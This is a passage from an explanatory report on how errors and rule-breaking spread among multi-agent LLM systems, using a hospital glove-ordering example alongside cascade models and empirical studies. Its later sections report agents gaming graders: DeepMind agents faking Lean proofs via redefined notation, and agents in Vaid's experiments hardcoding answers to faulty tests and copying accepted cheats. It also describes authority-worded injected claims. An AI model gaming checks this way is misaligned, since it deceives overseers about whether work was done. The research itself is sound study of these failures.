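| Shared causes | Agents depend on the same model, prompt, tool or data | Tight, if the hospital and supplier use the same model | Use different models, or check totals with ordinary software |

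Perrow's argument for slack is mainly about time, while the worries about free text and unannounced changes are mainly about interfaces. A system of agents can easily have loose interfaces and still be tightly coupled in the other two ways.

Time coupling can tighten without anyone intending it. When a human salesperson answered the hospital's emails, each order took a few hours, which happened to give both sides time to spot mistakes. If the supplier gives the inbox to an agent, that delay disappears, even though the emails look the same.

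A shared cause can make agents fail together even when nothing links them. Suppose 100 hospitals each run a purchasing agent, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails each day, and the chance of ten or more failing on the same day is less than one in a million. Now suppose that every failure comes from a bad update to a model that all the hospitals use. All 100 agents then fail together on one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average is still one failure a day, but the hospitals can't help one another when all their agents fail at once.

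This is a common-cause failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) likewise argues that, in a fleet of coding agents, the harm from a bad model update does not average out as the fleet grows. The paper recommends removing the agents' most destructive permissions or granting them to only some agents.

Using different models helps, but perhaps less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and others, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

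Perrow treated shared components as a source of complexity, not of tight coupling. His example was a heat exchanger that takes heat from one part of a plant and supplies it to another. This saves fuel, but if the exchanger fails, it disrupts both parts. Companies have a similar reason to run many agents on one model, since one model costs less to buy and maintain than several.

### How far does one error travel?

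A branching model gives a rough answer. Suppose that k agents read each wrong output, and that each reader accepts it with probability p and then produces a wrong output of its own. One failure causes an average of k × p new failures. With four readers and a 20% chance of acceptance, that is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Those 0.8 failures cause 0.64 more, and so on. Counting the first failure, the average total is

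1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If p rises to 0.3, each failure causes 1.2 others on average, and the sum has no limit. The tenth round alone adds about 6 failures on average, and the thirtieth about 237. The error may still die out early by luck, since there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that none of the first four readers accepts it.

| Chance of acceptance (p), with four readers | New failures per failure (kp) | Average total | Chance of runaway growth |
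|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 | 0% |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | No limit | 40% |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | No limit | 77% |

Small changes have large effects when kp is close to 1. Raising p from 0.20 to 0.24 makes the average total five times as large. At p = 0.20, adding one more reader brings kp to exactly 1, and the average total no longer has a limit.

Different kinds of coupling affect different parts of this calculation. Free-text messages probably raise p, because an agent has fewer grounds for rejecting them, and a shared file can raise k, because anyone with access can read it. Time coupling determines how long a round takes. Thirty rounds take half an hour at one round a minute but a month at one round a day, which gives people more time to step in.

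The model makes several assumptions:

- Every wrong output has the same number of readers, and every reader is equally likely to accept it.
- Each reader's decision is independent of the others'.
- There are always new agents for the error to reach.
- Nobody corrects the error or warns the others.

The third assumption always fails eventually. The glove order has only three agents, so "runaway growth" can mean at most that all three fail. In a larger system, it means the error reaches a substantial share of the agents before it runs out of new ones to reach.

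The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In the most extreme case, if one copy accepts an error, they all do. With p = 0.2, one error in five would then reach every connected agent, and the other four would not spread. The average, kp, would still be 0.8, which would be very misleading because that value ought to mean that errors stay contained.

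Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt the model to agents that talk for many rounds and may later drop an error. In their version, an error initially grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an error passes along one link in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it in a round. A is the table of which agents read which others, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the network multiplies its inputs. If every agent reads four others and has four readers, ρ(A) is 4. With β = 0.2, the error then grows unless δ is at least 0.8. The simple branching model corresponds to δ = 1, where each agent passes the error on once and then drops it.

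This makes recovery very important. Xie and colleagues planted errors in groups of agents with four network shapes and fitted the model to the results. Their estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents that had accepted an error almost never dropped it. Their model assumes that each attempt to pass on an error is independent. The formula also never predicts growth in a one-way chain with no loops, because ρ(A) is zero there, even though an error can travel from one end of the chain to the other.

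Agents differ in how readily they accept errors. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) therefore measures each agent's response to errors and combines the measurements to predict how strongly errors will spread through the system.

### When one wrong message is not enough

Some agents change their answer only when several sources agree, which *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* calls complex contagion. In simple contagion, which the branching model describes, each exposure has an independent chance of success. A single handoff is usually closer to simple contagion. Voting on or discussing an answer is probably closer to complex contagion, as is behavioural contagion, where an agent copies behaviour it has seen in others.

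*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies agents that switch from 0 to 1 when at least a certain fraction of their neighbours have done so, and never switch back. If the threshold is 18%, an agent with five neighbours switches as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20%. An agent with six neighbours needs two of them to switch first, because one in six is 16.7%. Watts calls an agent "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can make it switch.

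A large cascade can start only if enough vulnerable agents are connected to one another. Once these agents have switched, more resistant agents may have several switched neighbours instead of one, and they start to switch too. The cascade can then spread to almost the entire connected network.

Watts simulated networks of 10,000 agents and switched on one agent in each. With a threshold of 18%, large cascades occurred only when agents had between about one and six neighbours on average. The network was too fragmented below that range, and above it most agents had too many neighbours for a single active one to switch them on. Adding links can therefore help a failure spread at first and then help contain it, which never happens in the branching model.

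Networks near the upper end of this range look safer than they are. Almost every disturbance dies out immediately, but very occasionally one that looks just like the others spreads to nearly the whole network. In one set of 1,000 trials, this happened once. If a company's agents have recovered from hundreds of small errors, that is therefore weak evidence that the next error will stay small.

It would also be hard to get a warning of a large cascade. *The CASE Framework* (2026) suggests that companies track the sizes of their cascades and treat a growing share of large ones as a sign of danger. In Watts's model, this might work near the lower end of the range, where cascades come in all sizes. It would probably fail near the upper end, where almost every cascade is either tiny or total.

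#### Hubs and clusters

A hub is an agent or file with many more links than the rest. Suppose one coordinating agent exchanges messages with 16 others, which don't exchange messages with each other. The agents average fewer than two links each, but ρ(A) is 4, as high as in a network where every agent has four links. An error that reaches the hub can reach every other agent in the next round.

In Watts's threshold model, networks with a few hubs and many poorly connected agents were more stable against random disturbances than networks with evenly distributed links, but a disturbance that began at a hub was much more likely to spread. When large cascades are rare, a disturbance at a hub with 40 neighbours is roughly ten times as likely to start one as a disturbance at an average agent with 4. This is worrying if an attacker can choose which agent to disrupt first.

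Clustering means that an agent's neighbours are also linked to one another. In simple contagion, it tends to slow the spread because many messages reach agents that already have the error. But clustering can help an error spread when agents need several sources before they accept a claim. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts a price increase only if two sources confirm it. If a market-research agent copies the sales agent's mistake and the purchasing agent reads both, the mistake appears to be confirmed by two sources.

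*Cognitive cascades* compared simulations on random networks with those on more clustered networks of 500 agents. Simple cascades spread much more slowly on the clustered networks. Threshold cascades did spread there, but the results varied a lot between runs. Watts's calculations assume the agents around the starting point aren't linked to one another, so they leave out clustering.

Watts also found that varied thresholds made large cascades more likely, because the agents with the lowest thresholds could start them. This complicates the advice to use a mixture of models, which reduces the risk that all agents share one fault but may also add an agent that is especially easy to mislead.

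### Decentralisation reduces coupling but adds complexity

Giving each agent more independence could reduce the danger of tight coupling, but it may also make the system more complex. In Perrow's theory, as Williams and Yampolskiy describe it, decentralisation reduces coupling but increases complexity, and centralisation does the reverse. An organisation therefore struggles to reduce both at once.

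The CASE paper expresses the risk of a group of agents as the sum of their individual risks, plus terms for pairs of agents and for larger groups. The formula counts each direction within a pair separately, so 3 agents have 6 pairwise terms and 10 agents have 90. Many of these terms may be zero, but finding out which ones takes more than tests of single agents, which can't measure any of them.

Programmers face a similar trade-off. O'Reilly's *Loose Coupling*, a chapter on software design, warns that loose coupling makes systems more complex and so harder to develop or maintain. One example is a program that sends a message and carries on without waiting for the answer. If the sales agent worked this way, it could book a delivery van before the hospital approved the order. It could then keep working during a delay at the hospital, but someone would have to decide what to do with the van if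 the hospital rejected the order.

Perrow saw a conflict between local and central control. People close to an unexpected problem need the freedom to act immediately, but in a tightly coupled system their actions affect everyone else, so someone at the centre needs control. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which operate for long periods without major accidents, think organisations can have both. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, high-reliability organisations let local staff make decisions but give everyone the same goals, training and safety culture.

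It isn't obvious how to copy this with AI agents. The closest equivalent to a common culture may be a common model or set of instructions, but that is also a shared cause of failure. People with the same training still notice different things, while a hundred copies of one agent may all overlook the same thing.

Slack can also disappear just when an organisation needs it. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss Snook's idea of "practical drift", in which people gradually depart from written procedures because their own methods are more efficient. The system becomes looser and works well for a while. Then an emergency forces the parts to work closely together again, and people are no longer prepared for that.

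For example, the hospital's written procedure might require a clerk to compare every delivery with its order. After a year without problems, the clerk stops, because the storeroom holds two months of gloves, enough to cover any mistake. Then an outbreak uses up the gloves in a week, and the hospital needs every delivery to be correct and on time. The system is now tightly coupled, but the clerk is out of practice and nobody knows which of the agents' orders are reliable.

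### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about how agents will behave in experiments:

| Test | If slack contains failures | If loose links spread failures |
|---|---|---|
| Plant an error in one agent's output | Most errors die out before reaching the final result | Most errors reach the final result |
| Add a delay before payment | Losses fall because people have time to react | Losses fall only if someone checks the order against the original request |
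| Replace free text with a form | Errors spread about as far as before | Errors spread less far |
| Remove direct messages between agents | Failures stay with the agents where they began | Failures still spread through shared files |

Separating the kinds of coupling leads to a third set of predictions. Delays should help most where people can recognise an error and undo it. Forms should help most where information is missing or badly formed, and do little about a wrong number entered in the right field. Giving agents different models instead of a shared one should reduce simultaneous failures even if the agents never communicate. If it doesn't, either the models are too similar or the failures have another common cause, perhaps a prompt or data source that the agents still share.

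## How do ordinary errors pass from one agent to the next?

An error passes from one agent to the next when the receiving agent treats it as correct and builds on it. This can happen without an attacker, even when every agent has a sensible reason for accepting what it received.

### One mistake and three agents

Suppose the hospital splits its purchasing agent into three. A planner decides what to buy, an executor fills in the order, and a checker reviews the order before it goes to the supplier. The storeroom report shows that the wards used 100 boxes of gloves in the last reporting period, which was two weeks long. The planner mistakenly treats the period as one week. To get four weeks of stock, it writes "Order 400 boxes (four weeks at 100 a week)", when the right number is 200.

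The planner accepts its own reading because nothing in the text contradicts it. The executor accepts the 400 because its job is to carry out the plan, and the plan gives a definite number and a reason for it. It never sees the storeroom report, so it enters 400 boxes at $5 each, for a total of $2,000. The checker compares the order with the plan and approves it because the quantities match, the price is under the $6 limit, and the multiplication is right.

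The checker tested whether the order followed from the plan, and it did. The checker could have caught the mistake only by going back to the storeroom report. Its approval also makes the mistake less likely to be caught later, because anyone who reads the order will see that it passed a check.

Even rare mistakes add up over a long chain. If each of ten handoffs is 97% reliable, and any one error spoils the result, the chance of a correct result is

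0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%

If the agents catch and fix half of the errors at the step where they occur, each handoff becomes 98.5% reliable, and the chance of a correct result after ten handoffs rises to 0.985¹⁰, or 86%. If every later agent also had an independent 50% chance of catching each remaining error, about 97% of results would be correct. Nearly half of the possible benefit of checking therefore depends on later agents rechecking what earlier agents settled, which the glove checker didn't do.

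How errors spread also depends on the task. Reid and colleagues point out that errors surface quickly in software engineering because a program can test the output. A long-range plan has no correct answer to test it against, so early errors compound with every step.

### What 1,642 recorded runs show

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) examines 1,642 records of agents working together in seven frameworks, which are software kits for building multi-agent systems. Two of them, ChatDev and MetaGPT, imitate a software company, with agents playing managers, programmers and testers. Human experts identified 14 failure modes in a subset of the records, and a language model then labelled the rest. The experts agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

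The failure modes fall into three groups. System design issues include agents that repeat steps or fail to stop when they should. Inter-agent misalignment includes agents that ignore one another's input or fail to ask for clarification. Task verification covers missing, incomplete or wrong checks. In one case, the checker for a chess program confirmed that the code compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess.

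Misalignment between agents made up about 32% of the failures. The 37% figure that still circulates, for example in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), comes from an earlier version of the study with only about 200 records. The study's three groups classify failures by what went wrong in a run, not by how far the error travelled, so even 32% may be too high for errors that pass between agents. The largest mode in the group, at 13%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action, which can also occur in a lone agent. However, the group can also leave out errors that do pass between agents. The glove mistake would probably count as a verification failure, although it passed through two handoffs.

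The models were from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which are now old. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies the same list of categories to systems built on two newer models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The categories are therefore still in use, though the percentages may have changed.

The list of failure modes changes when agents have separate owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the list with the failures of agents that work for different parties and keep private records. Three of the 14 modes (repeated steps, lost conversation history and conversations that restart) don't arise there because they depend on a shared process. Other modes become more acute, and some new ones appear that require separate owners or private information. Most of the experiments below use agents that share one owner and one workspace,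 so they are only a rough guide to the hospital and its supplier.

### Where errors start, and who repairs them

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) recorded the answer at every stage of a planner, executor and critic pipeline. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet (the paper names 3.5 in one place and 4 in another) on 673 multiple-choice questions covering programming, logic and standardised exams. Each question has a known answer, so Barrak could tell when an agent corrected a wrong answer and when it changed a right answer to a wrong one.

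The planner's errors did the most damage. On the exam questions, Gemini made a wrong plan in 7% of cases, Claude in 13% and GPT-4o in 40%. Later agents repaired some of these mistakes. Claude had the highest repair rate, at 10% as an executor, compared with 1.3% for Gemini in the same role. These rates are probably shares of all questions, including those with nothing to repair, because the scoring marks repairs question by question. Agents turned a right answer into a wrong one in 0.25% to 1.9% of cases.

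Barrak concludes that the planner has the most influence over whether the pipeline fails. The method of assigning blame favors this conclusion, because an error that starts with the planner and gets past two more agents counts against the planner alone. In the glove example, the planner would take all the blame, although the checker could have opened the storeroom report.

The last agent in a pipeline can also introduce errors. Gemini alone answered 99.2% of the programming questions correctly, but accuracy fell to 71.7% in two simple pipelines that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o. That is close to the 69.3% GPT-4o scored alone, so it seems to have discarded many correct answers. Adding a structured handoff brought both pipelines back to at least 98% and raised the score of an all-Claude pipeline by 36 points. On the logic questions, though, no pipeline gained more than seven points.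 A better handoff helps an agent use the previous agent's work, but it can't supply reasoning that neither agent is capable of.

### How one error became a group's opinion

Barrak's agents passed their work along once. Agents that keep talking can expose one another to the same error many times, and Xie and colleagues built their version of the branching model for this case. As before, β is the chance that the error passes along one link in one round. If an agent reads m others that repeat the error, its chance of accepting it in that round is

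1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

In a group where every agent reads every other, β, the chance that an agent accepts the error from one source, was estimated at 0.37. At that rate, the chance rises to 60% with two sources and 84% with four. Each agent that accepts the error makes the others more likely to accept it, and in the fitted model hardly any agent ever changes back.

These estimates come from a very artificial test in which five agents talked for five rounds and the "error" was a random codeword they had no reason to reject. But when the researchers fitted the model to records of agents spreading actual false claims, the estimated chance of dropping a claim was still no more than 2% per round.

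The main experiment used a more realistic error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Xie and colleagues put it in one agent's instructions in each of six frameworks, which ran three or four agents apiece. LangChain and MetaGPT arrange agents in a chain, LangGraph and CrewAI put a coordinator at the centre, and AutoGen and CAMEL use a group chat. Every agent adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in LangChain.

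In the chains, the error passed from one agent to the next. In the coordinated groups, it spread to many agents at once after the coordinator repeated it, and in the group chats it reached everyone within about three messages. The groups included reviewers or quality-assurance agents, but they didn't reliably stop the error.

This result is limited evidence about how ordinary errors spread, because an agent has good reason to trust its own instructions. When the researchers instead put a bare false claim in an ordinary message, it reached the final result in less than 12% of runs in every combination of framework and task except one, where the figure was 47%. Wording the same claim as an official instruction, with phrases such as "per company policy", raised the figure to between 85% and 100% in every framework except CrewAI.

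So apparent authority made most of the difference. That wording was a deliberate attack, but an ordinary error can also appear authoritative without an attack. In the glove example, the executor received the 400 boxes as part of a plan from the agent responsible for planning, rather than as a stray remark that the hospital might need them.

The later an error is corrected, the more work there also is to undo. If the hospital finds the glove mistake after the supplier has packed the boxes, fixing the number in the plan is no longer enough. When Xie and colleagues intervened at step 2, an average of 1.0 rounds of work already contained the error, compared with 3.9 at step 6. Some increase is inevitable because the agents produce more work in the meantime, and the experiment doesn't show how often late corrections fail.

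#### Checking every message

Xie and colleagues also built software that checks each message before it reaches the next agent. It splits the message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence and a request to rewrite them. Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it, and the software has three settings for these.

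| Protection | Claims that the record can't settle | Runs whose final result avoided the error | Runs with a usable, error-free result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | No record | 32% | 32% | 92 |
| Speed setting | Pass with a warning | 89% | 88% | 150 |
| Balanced setting | Check those from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 180 |
| Strict setting | Check all of them | 94% | 93% | 218 |

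Compared with self-review, the speed setting added about a minute to each usable result and the strict setting about two. The strict setting also used 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). A hospital ordering gloves could wait two minutes, but a trading system might not be able to.

Some results were weaker than the averages across the three frameworks. In LangGraph, the speed setting blocked only 58% of the claims worded as official instructions. The software also looked up uncertain claims in a knowledge base that the researchers had built, so it would be less useful where nobody has written down the relevant fact, such as the length of the storeroom's reporting period.

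Two rival methods, a guardrail that screens whole messages and a system that restricts which agent can act next, kept the error out of the final result in 79% and 76% of runs. But they produced usable results in only 11% and 16%, because they often stopped the work along with the error.

The researchers then removed parts of their software to see which ones mattered. When the software could detect false claims but not block them or send them back, the messages still reached the next agent, and only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection. This version still used almost five times as many tokens as the unprotected system.

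### Is a coordinator safer than a group chat?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent layouts. It tested 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark, on tasks ranging from financial analysis to fixing software. The nine models were newer than those in most of the earlier work and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every layout had the same total reasoning budget.

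The study is best known for its "error amplification" figures, which range from 4.4 for agents with a coordinator to 17.2 for independent agents. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produce, how much extra work comes from coordination failures. They don't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues put the task failure rate of multi-agent systems at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, and their average success rates imply even lower ratios for most layouts.

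| Layout | How the agents connect | Amplification in the records | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | No other agents | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Software joins their answers without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | All agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | All messages go through a coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
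| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column divides each layout's failure rate by that of a single agent. For independent agents, it is 63.0 / 53.4, or 1.18.

The independent agents never communicate with one another, so their high error amplification figure can't come from one agent misleading the next. Their errors go into the final answer because nothing compares the agents' answers. Error amplification by itself no longer predicted performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the layouts, such as how efficiently the agents worked.

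Numerical drift, the build-up of rounding and unit mistakes over several steps, occurred at rates of 21% to 24% with a single agent and 18% in the centralised and decentralised layouts, but 26% in the hybrid layout, where rounding errors spread between agents. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, were rare with a coordinator (1.8%) or in a debate (3.2%) but rose to 12.4% in the hybrid layout, where more links gave the agents more ways to misunderstand one another.

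The kind of task mattered more than how the agents were organized. Agents with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where they could research different parts of a company in parallel. On a planning task in Minecraft, every group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the item. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed its own agent. The extra handoffs used up the budget and created more chances for mistakes.

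These results favour a coordinator for limiting amplification and, very slightly, a debate for finishing tasks. Xie and colleagues' results seem to count both for and against using a coordinator. In LangGraph, an error planted in the coordinator spread to 100% of the group, while an error planted in a worker had an infection rate of 9.7%. The figures for CrewAI were 100% and 15.9%.

Where the error starts explains much of the conflict. A coordinator can filter out its workers' errors, but it sends its own to all of them. If LangGraph's coordinator and three workers are equally likely to make the first mistake, the average rate is (100 + 3 × 9.7) / 4, or about 32%. If the coordinator makes the first mistake nine times in ten, the average is 91%. In the two group chats, the planted error reached every agent. A coordinator is therefore a good choice when it is more reliable than its workers,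 or when someone checks its messages especially carefully.

Even the 9.7% rate may make this layout look better than it is. One agent in a group of four is 25% of the group, so a rate below 25% suggests that the worker with the planted error often didn't repeat it, perhaps because the coordinator didn't call on that worker.

LangGraph and CrewAI both use a coordinator, but false claims worded as official instructions or security warnings reached the final result in at least 98% of runs in LangGraph and at most 52% in CrewAI. The shape of the network therefore can't fully explain how errors spread, and the rules for who speaks next and what the coordinator passes on probably matter as much.

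### When agents agree on the wrong answer

A false consensus is a wrong answer that several agents share, so their agreement looks like evidence for it. The agents may have shared a blind spot from the start, or some may have had the right answer and changed it after hearing from the others.

Suppose the hospital replaces its single checker with three, each of which wrongly approves 10% of bad orders. A bad order goes through if at least two approve it. If their errors are independent, the chance is

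3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If all three checkers always make the same errors, the chance is still 10%, and the hospital pays for three checkers to get the reliability of one. If they share errors half of the time and are independent otherwise, the chance is 6.4%, midway between 10% and the 2.8% for fully independent checkers.

Real models are somewhere between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the finding mentioned earlier, that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with three wrong options, chance would give 33%. Models with the same developer or the same architecture agreed more often, and the rate for two closely related Llama models was 97%. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better checkers may make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of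 them.

The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A vote among three checkers also depends on how often they are wrong about the same question, so the 60% can't be used directly as the vote's error rate. Two wrong checkers always agree when they can only approve or reject, but with three wrong options they may choose different ones and form no majority. In that case, if the checkers err independently 10% of the time but choose the same wrong option in 60% of joint errors, they produce a wrong majority about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 1.0% if they choose among the wrong options at random.

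*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how correlated errors can undermine a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes couldn't reveal which one.

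The evidence that mixing models helps is modest so far. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member. These tests measured success on one task, not whether the agents' errors were independent, so mixing could still help where a shared mistake would be especially harmful.

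Conformity can undo the benefit of a vote even when the agents use different models. Reid and colleagues describe conformity as agents reinforcing one another's errors instead of evaluating the evidence independently. If the second and third glove checkers always adopt the first one's verdict, the three checkers' combined error rate is back to 10%.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases from an experiment in which agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one, agents criticised each other's forecasts and dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint. Three cases can show that conformity happens, but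 not how often.

Agreement can be a good sign, since agents that exchange good evidence should end up agreeing. In Kim and colleagues' study, contradictions made up a median of 2.3% of the agents' text in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones. But very similar outputs were associated with slightly lower success, perhaps because the agents were duplicating one another's work.

An operator can tell a shared blind spot from conformity by saving each agent's answer before it sees the others' answers. If all three glove checkers had approved the 400 boxes before they communicated, more discussion among them would be unlikely to help, and the hospital would need a check against the storeroom report. If two had first rejected the order and then approved it after discussion, the hospital could count the votes before discussion starts.

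## How does rule-breaking spread among agents that rarely cheat alone?

Agents can pick up behaviour from each other that their instructions forbid. This is called behavioural contagion, and it differs from the spread of errors, which agents pass on because they believe them. Most of the evidence is about reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grading to earn a passing score.

Suppose the hospital gives each of its ten wards a purchasing agent, and a simple program approves any order with a unit price of $6 or less. One ward needs 100 boxes of special gloves, which cost $7 a box. Its agent orders them as 200 half-boxes at $3.50 each. The total is still $700, but now the program approves the order. The other nine agents can read the order file, where the half-box order is marked "approved".

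### Thirty-four conjectures in 27 minutes

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a real case in September 2026. They wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate, not whether it would cheat (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). They gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. The conjectures ranged from simple exercises to open questions.

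The agents had a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever a proof passed the grader, the system copied it into the library, where all the agents could study it. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that "any attempt to bypass verification will be detected", but only the grader enforced this rule.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta, while working around a bug in the grader, noticed that the grader blocked only four Lean commands. The command for defining local notation was not among them, so an agent could change what the symbols in a conjecture meant without changing its text. A student could use the same trick to "prove" that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes by first declaring that "prime" means "whole number".

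The group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in the next 27 minutes, about 1.3 a minute. That was twice the honest rate, although the leftover problems were presumably harder.

*Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that 9% of the agents used the exploit despite their instructions, and another 5% hesitated before using it. More agents objected (24%) than cheated. The other 62% never learned of the exploit because the problems ran out quickly.

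The agents that changed their minds had two main reasons. First, they saw false proofs pass the grader and enter the library, so the warning in their instructions looked like a bluff. Second, they were losing to agents that cheated. Solved problems left the pool, so an agent halfway through a genuine proof could lose its problem to another agent whose false proof took a fraction of the effort.

The objectors filed bug reports, proposed patches and warned their peers. One announced a boycott in its research journal, and another wrote on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" None of this worked, because the objectors could not withdraw a false proof, reopen a problem or repair the grader, and there was no jury of peers to do it for them. They had a private channel for complaints, but nobody monitored it.

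Agents that share a model may break the same rule because they independently have the same idea, rather than because they copy each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. One of DeepMind's objectors also said that it had discovered the exploit on its own. A single run with no comparison group can't separate the effects of copying, independent discovery and competitive pressure.

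### What happens when only the record changes

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, made the controlled comparisons that the DeepMind run lacked. The study consists of 17 preregistered experiments, meaning that Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance, with 20,111 agents. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round, and about 80% of the total used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.)

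Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing special code for particular test inputs. Under the instructions, an agent should write "ABORT" and explain why if the task was impossible. An honest agent could abort, or submit correct code and fail. A cheating agent might add a line that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

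Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted. In most experiments, software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing teammates cheat, though. The teams' instructions included an extra sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The records also came from live teammates, so a problem that made cheating tempting would probably produce both more cheats to see and more agents willing to copy them.

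A later experiment avoided both difficulties by planting the record. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, against 44% with none. The shares were 86% and 9% for GPT-4.1, and 58% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra. I​n other experiments, Vaid changed one feature at a time to find out what was driving the copying. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Change | What it isolates | Cheating before | Cheating after |
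|---|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat added to the record | Seeing an accepted cheat | 44% | 96% |
| The cheat shown as a teammate's work, not the agent's own earlier attempt | The influence of a teammate | 86% | 100% |
| Acceptance sentence removed | Knowing how acceptance works | 96% | 81% |
| Labels removed | The word "accepted" | 96% | 88% |
| Line added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | Continued approval | 96% | 68% |
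| Note added saying that the test was known to be faulty | Belief that the test is right | 95% | 81% |
| Six honest teammates that failed, instead of an empty record | Seeing honest work fail | 0% | 14% |

### Permission or method?

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission by showing what the group tolerates, as the word "approved" does in the hospital's file. It may also supply a method, such as the file's half-box trick, because it contains working code for a test that legitimate code can't pass.

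Putting three of the experiments together gives a rough idea of how much each one matters:

| | No cheat in the record | A cheat in the record |
|---|---|---|
| No information about acceptance | 6% | 64% |
| Told that passing code is accepted | 44% | 96% |

The experiments used partly different sets of problems, so small differences between these numbers mean little. But the 44% cheated with nothing to copy, so a demonstrated method can't explain their cheating. The 64% copied a cheat with no label or sentence about acceptance, which is hard to explain by official permission.

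The label experiments also support both explanations. Vaid showed agents identical code with different labels, and the odds of copying were 22 times higher when the cheat was marked as accepted than when it was marked as rejected, marked as reversed after acceptance, or left unlabelled. The code did not change, so something about acceptance must have made the difference. But 68% of agents copied the cheat even when the audit line showed that its acceptance had been reversed and the cheating agent penalised.

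Neither explanation is clear-cut. An agent can infer from "Accepted" that a trick is tolerated, but also that it works, and an agent trying only to pass would respond to the fact that it works. The note about the faulty test cut copying by GPT-4.1 from 86% to 44%, even though a cheat would still have passed, so perhaps some agents had also taken the accepted code as evidence that the project required the strange answer.

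Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour, so Vaid is right to give more weight to the labels. Vaid also looked for an internal sign of permission in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On a scale from 0 (the model's state when working alone) to 1 (its state when told that cheating was allowed), the model scored 0.49 with a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 with an unlabelled cheat. The confidence intervals overlap, so this result is only suggestive.

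### Rejections and warnings

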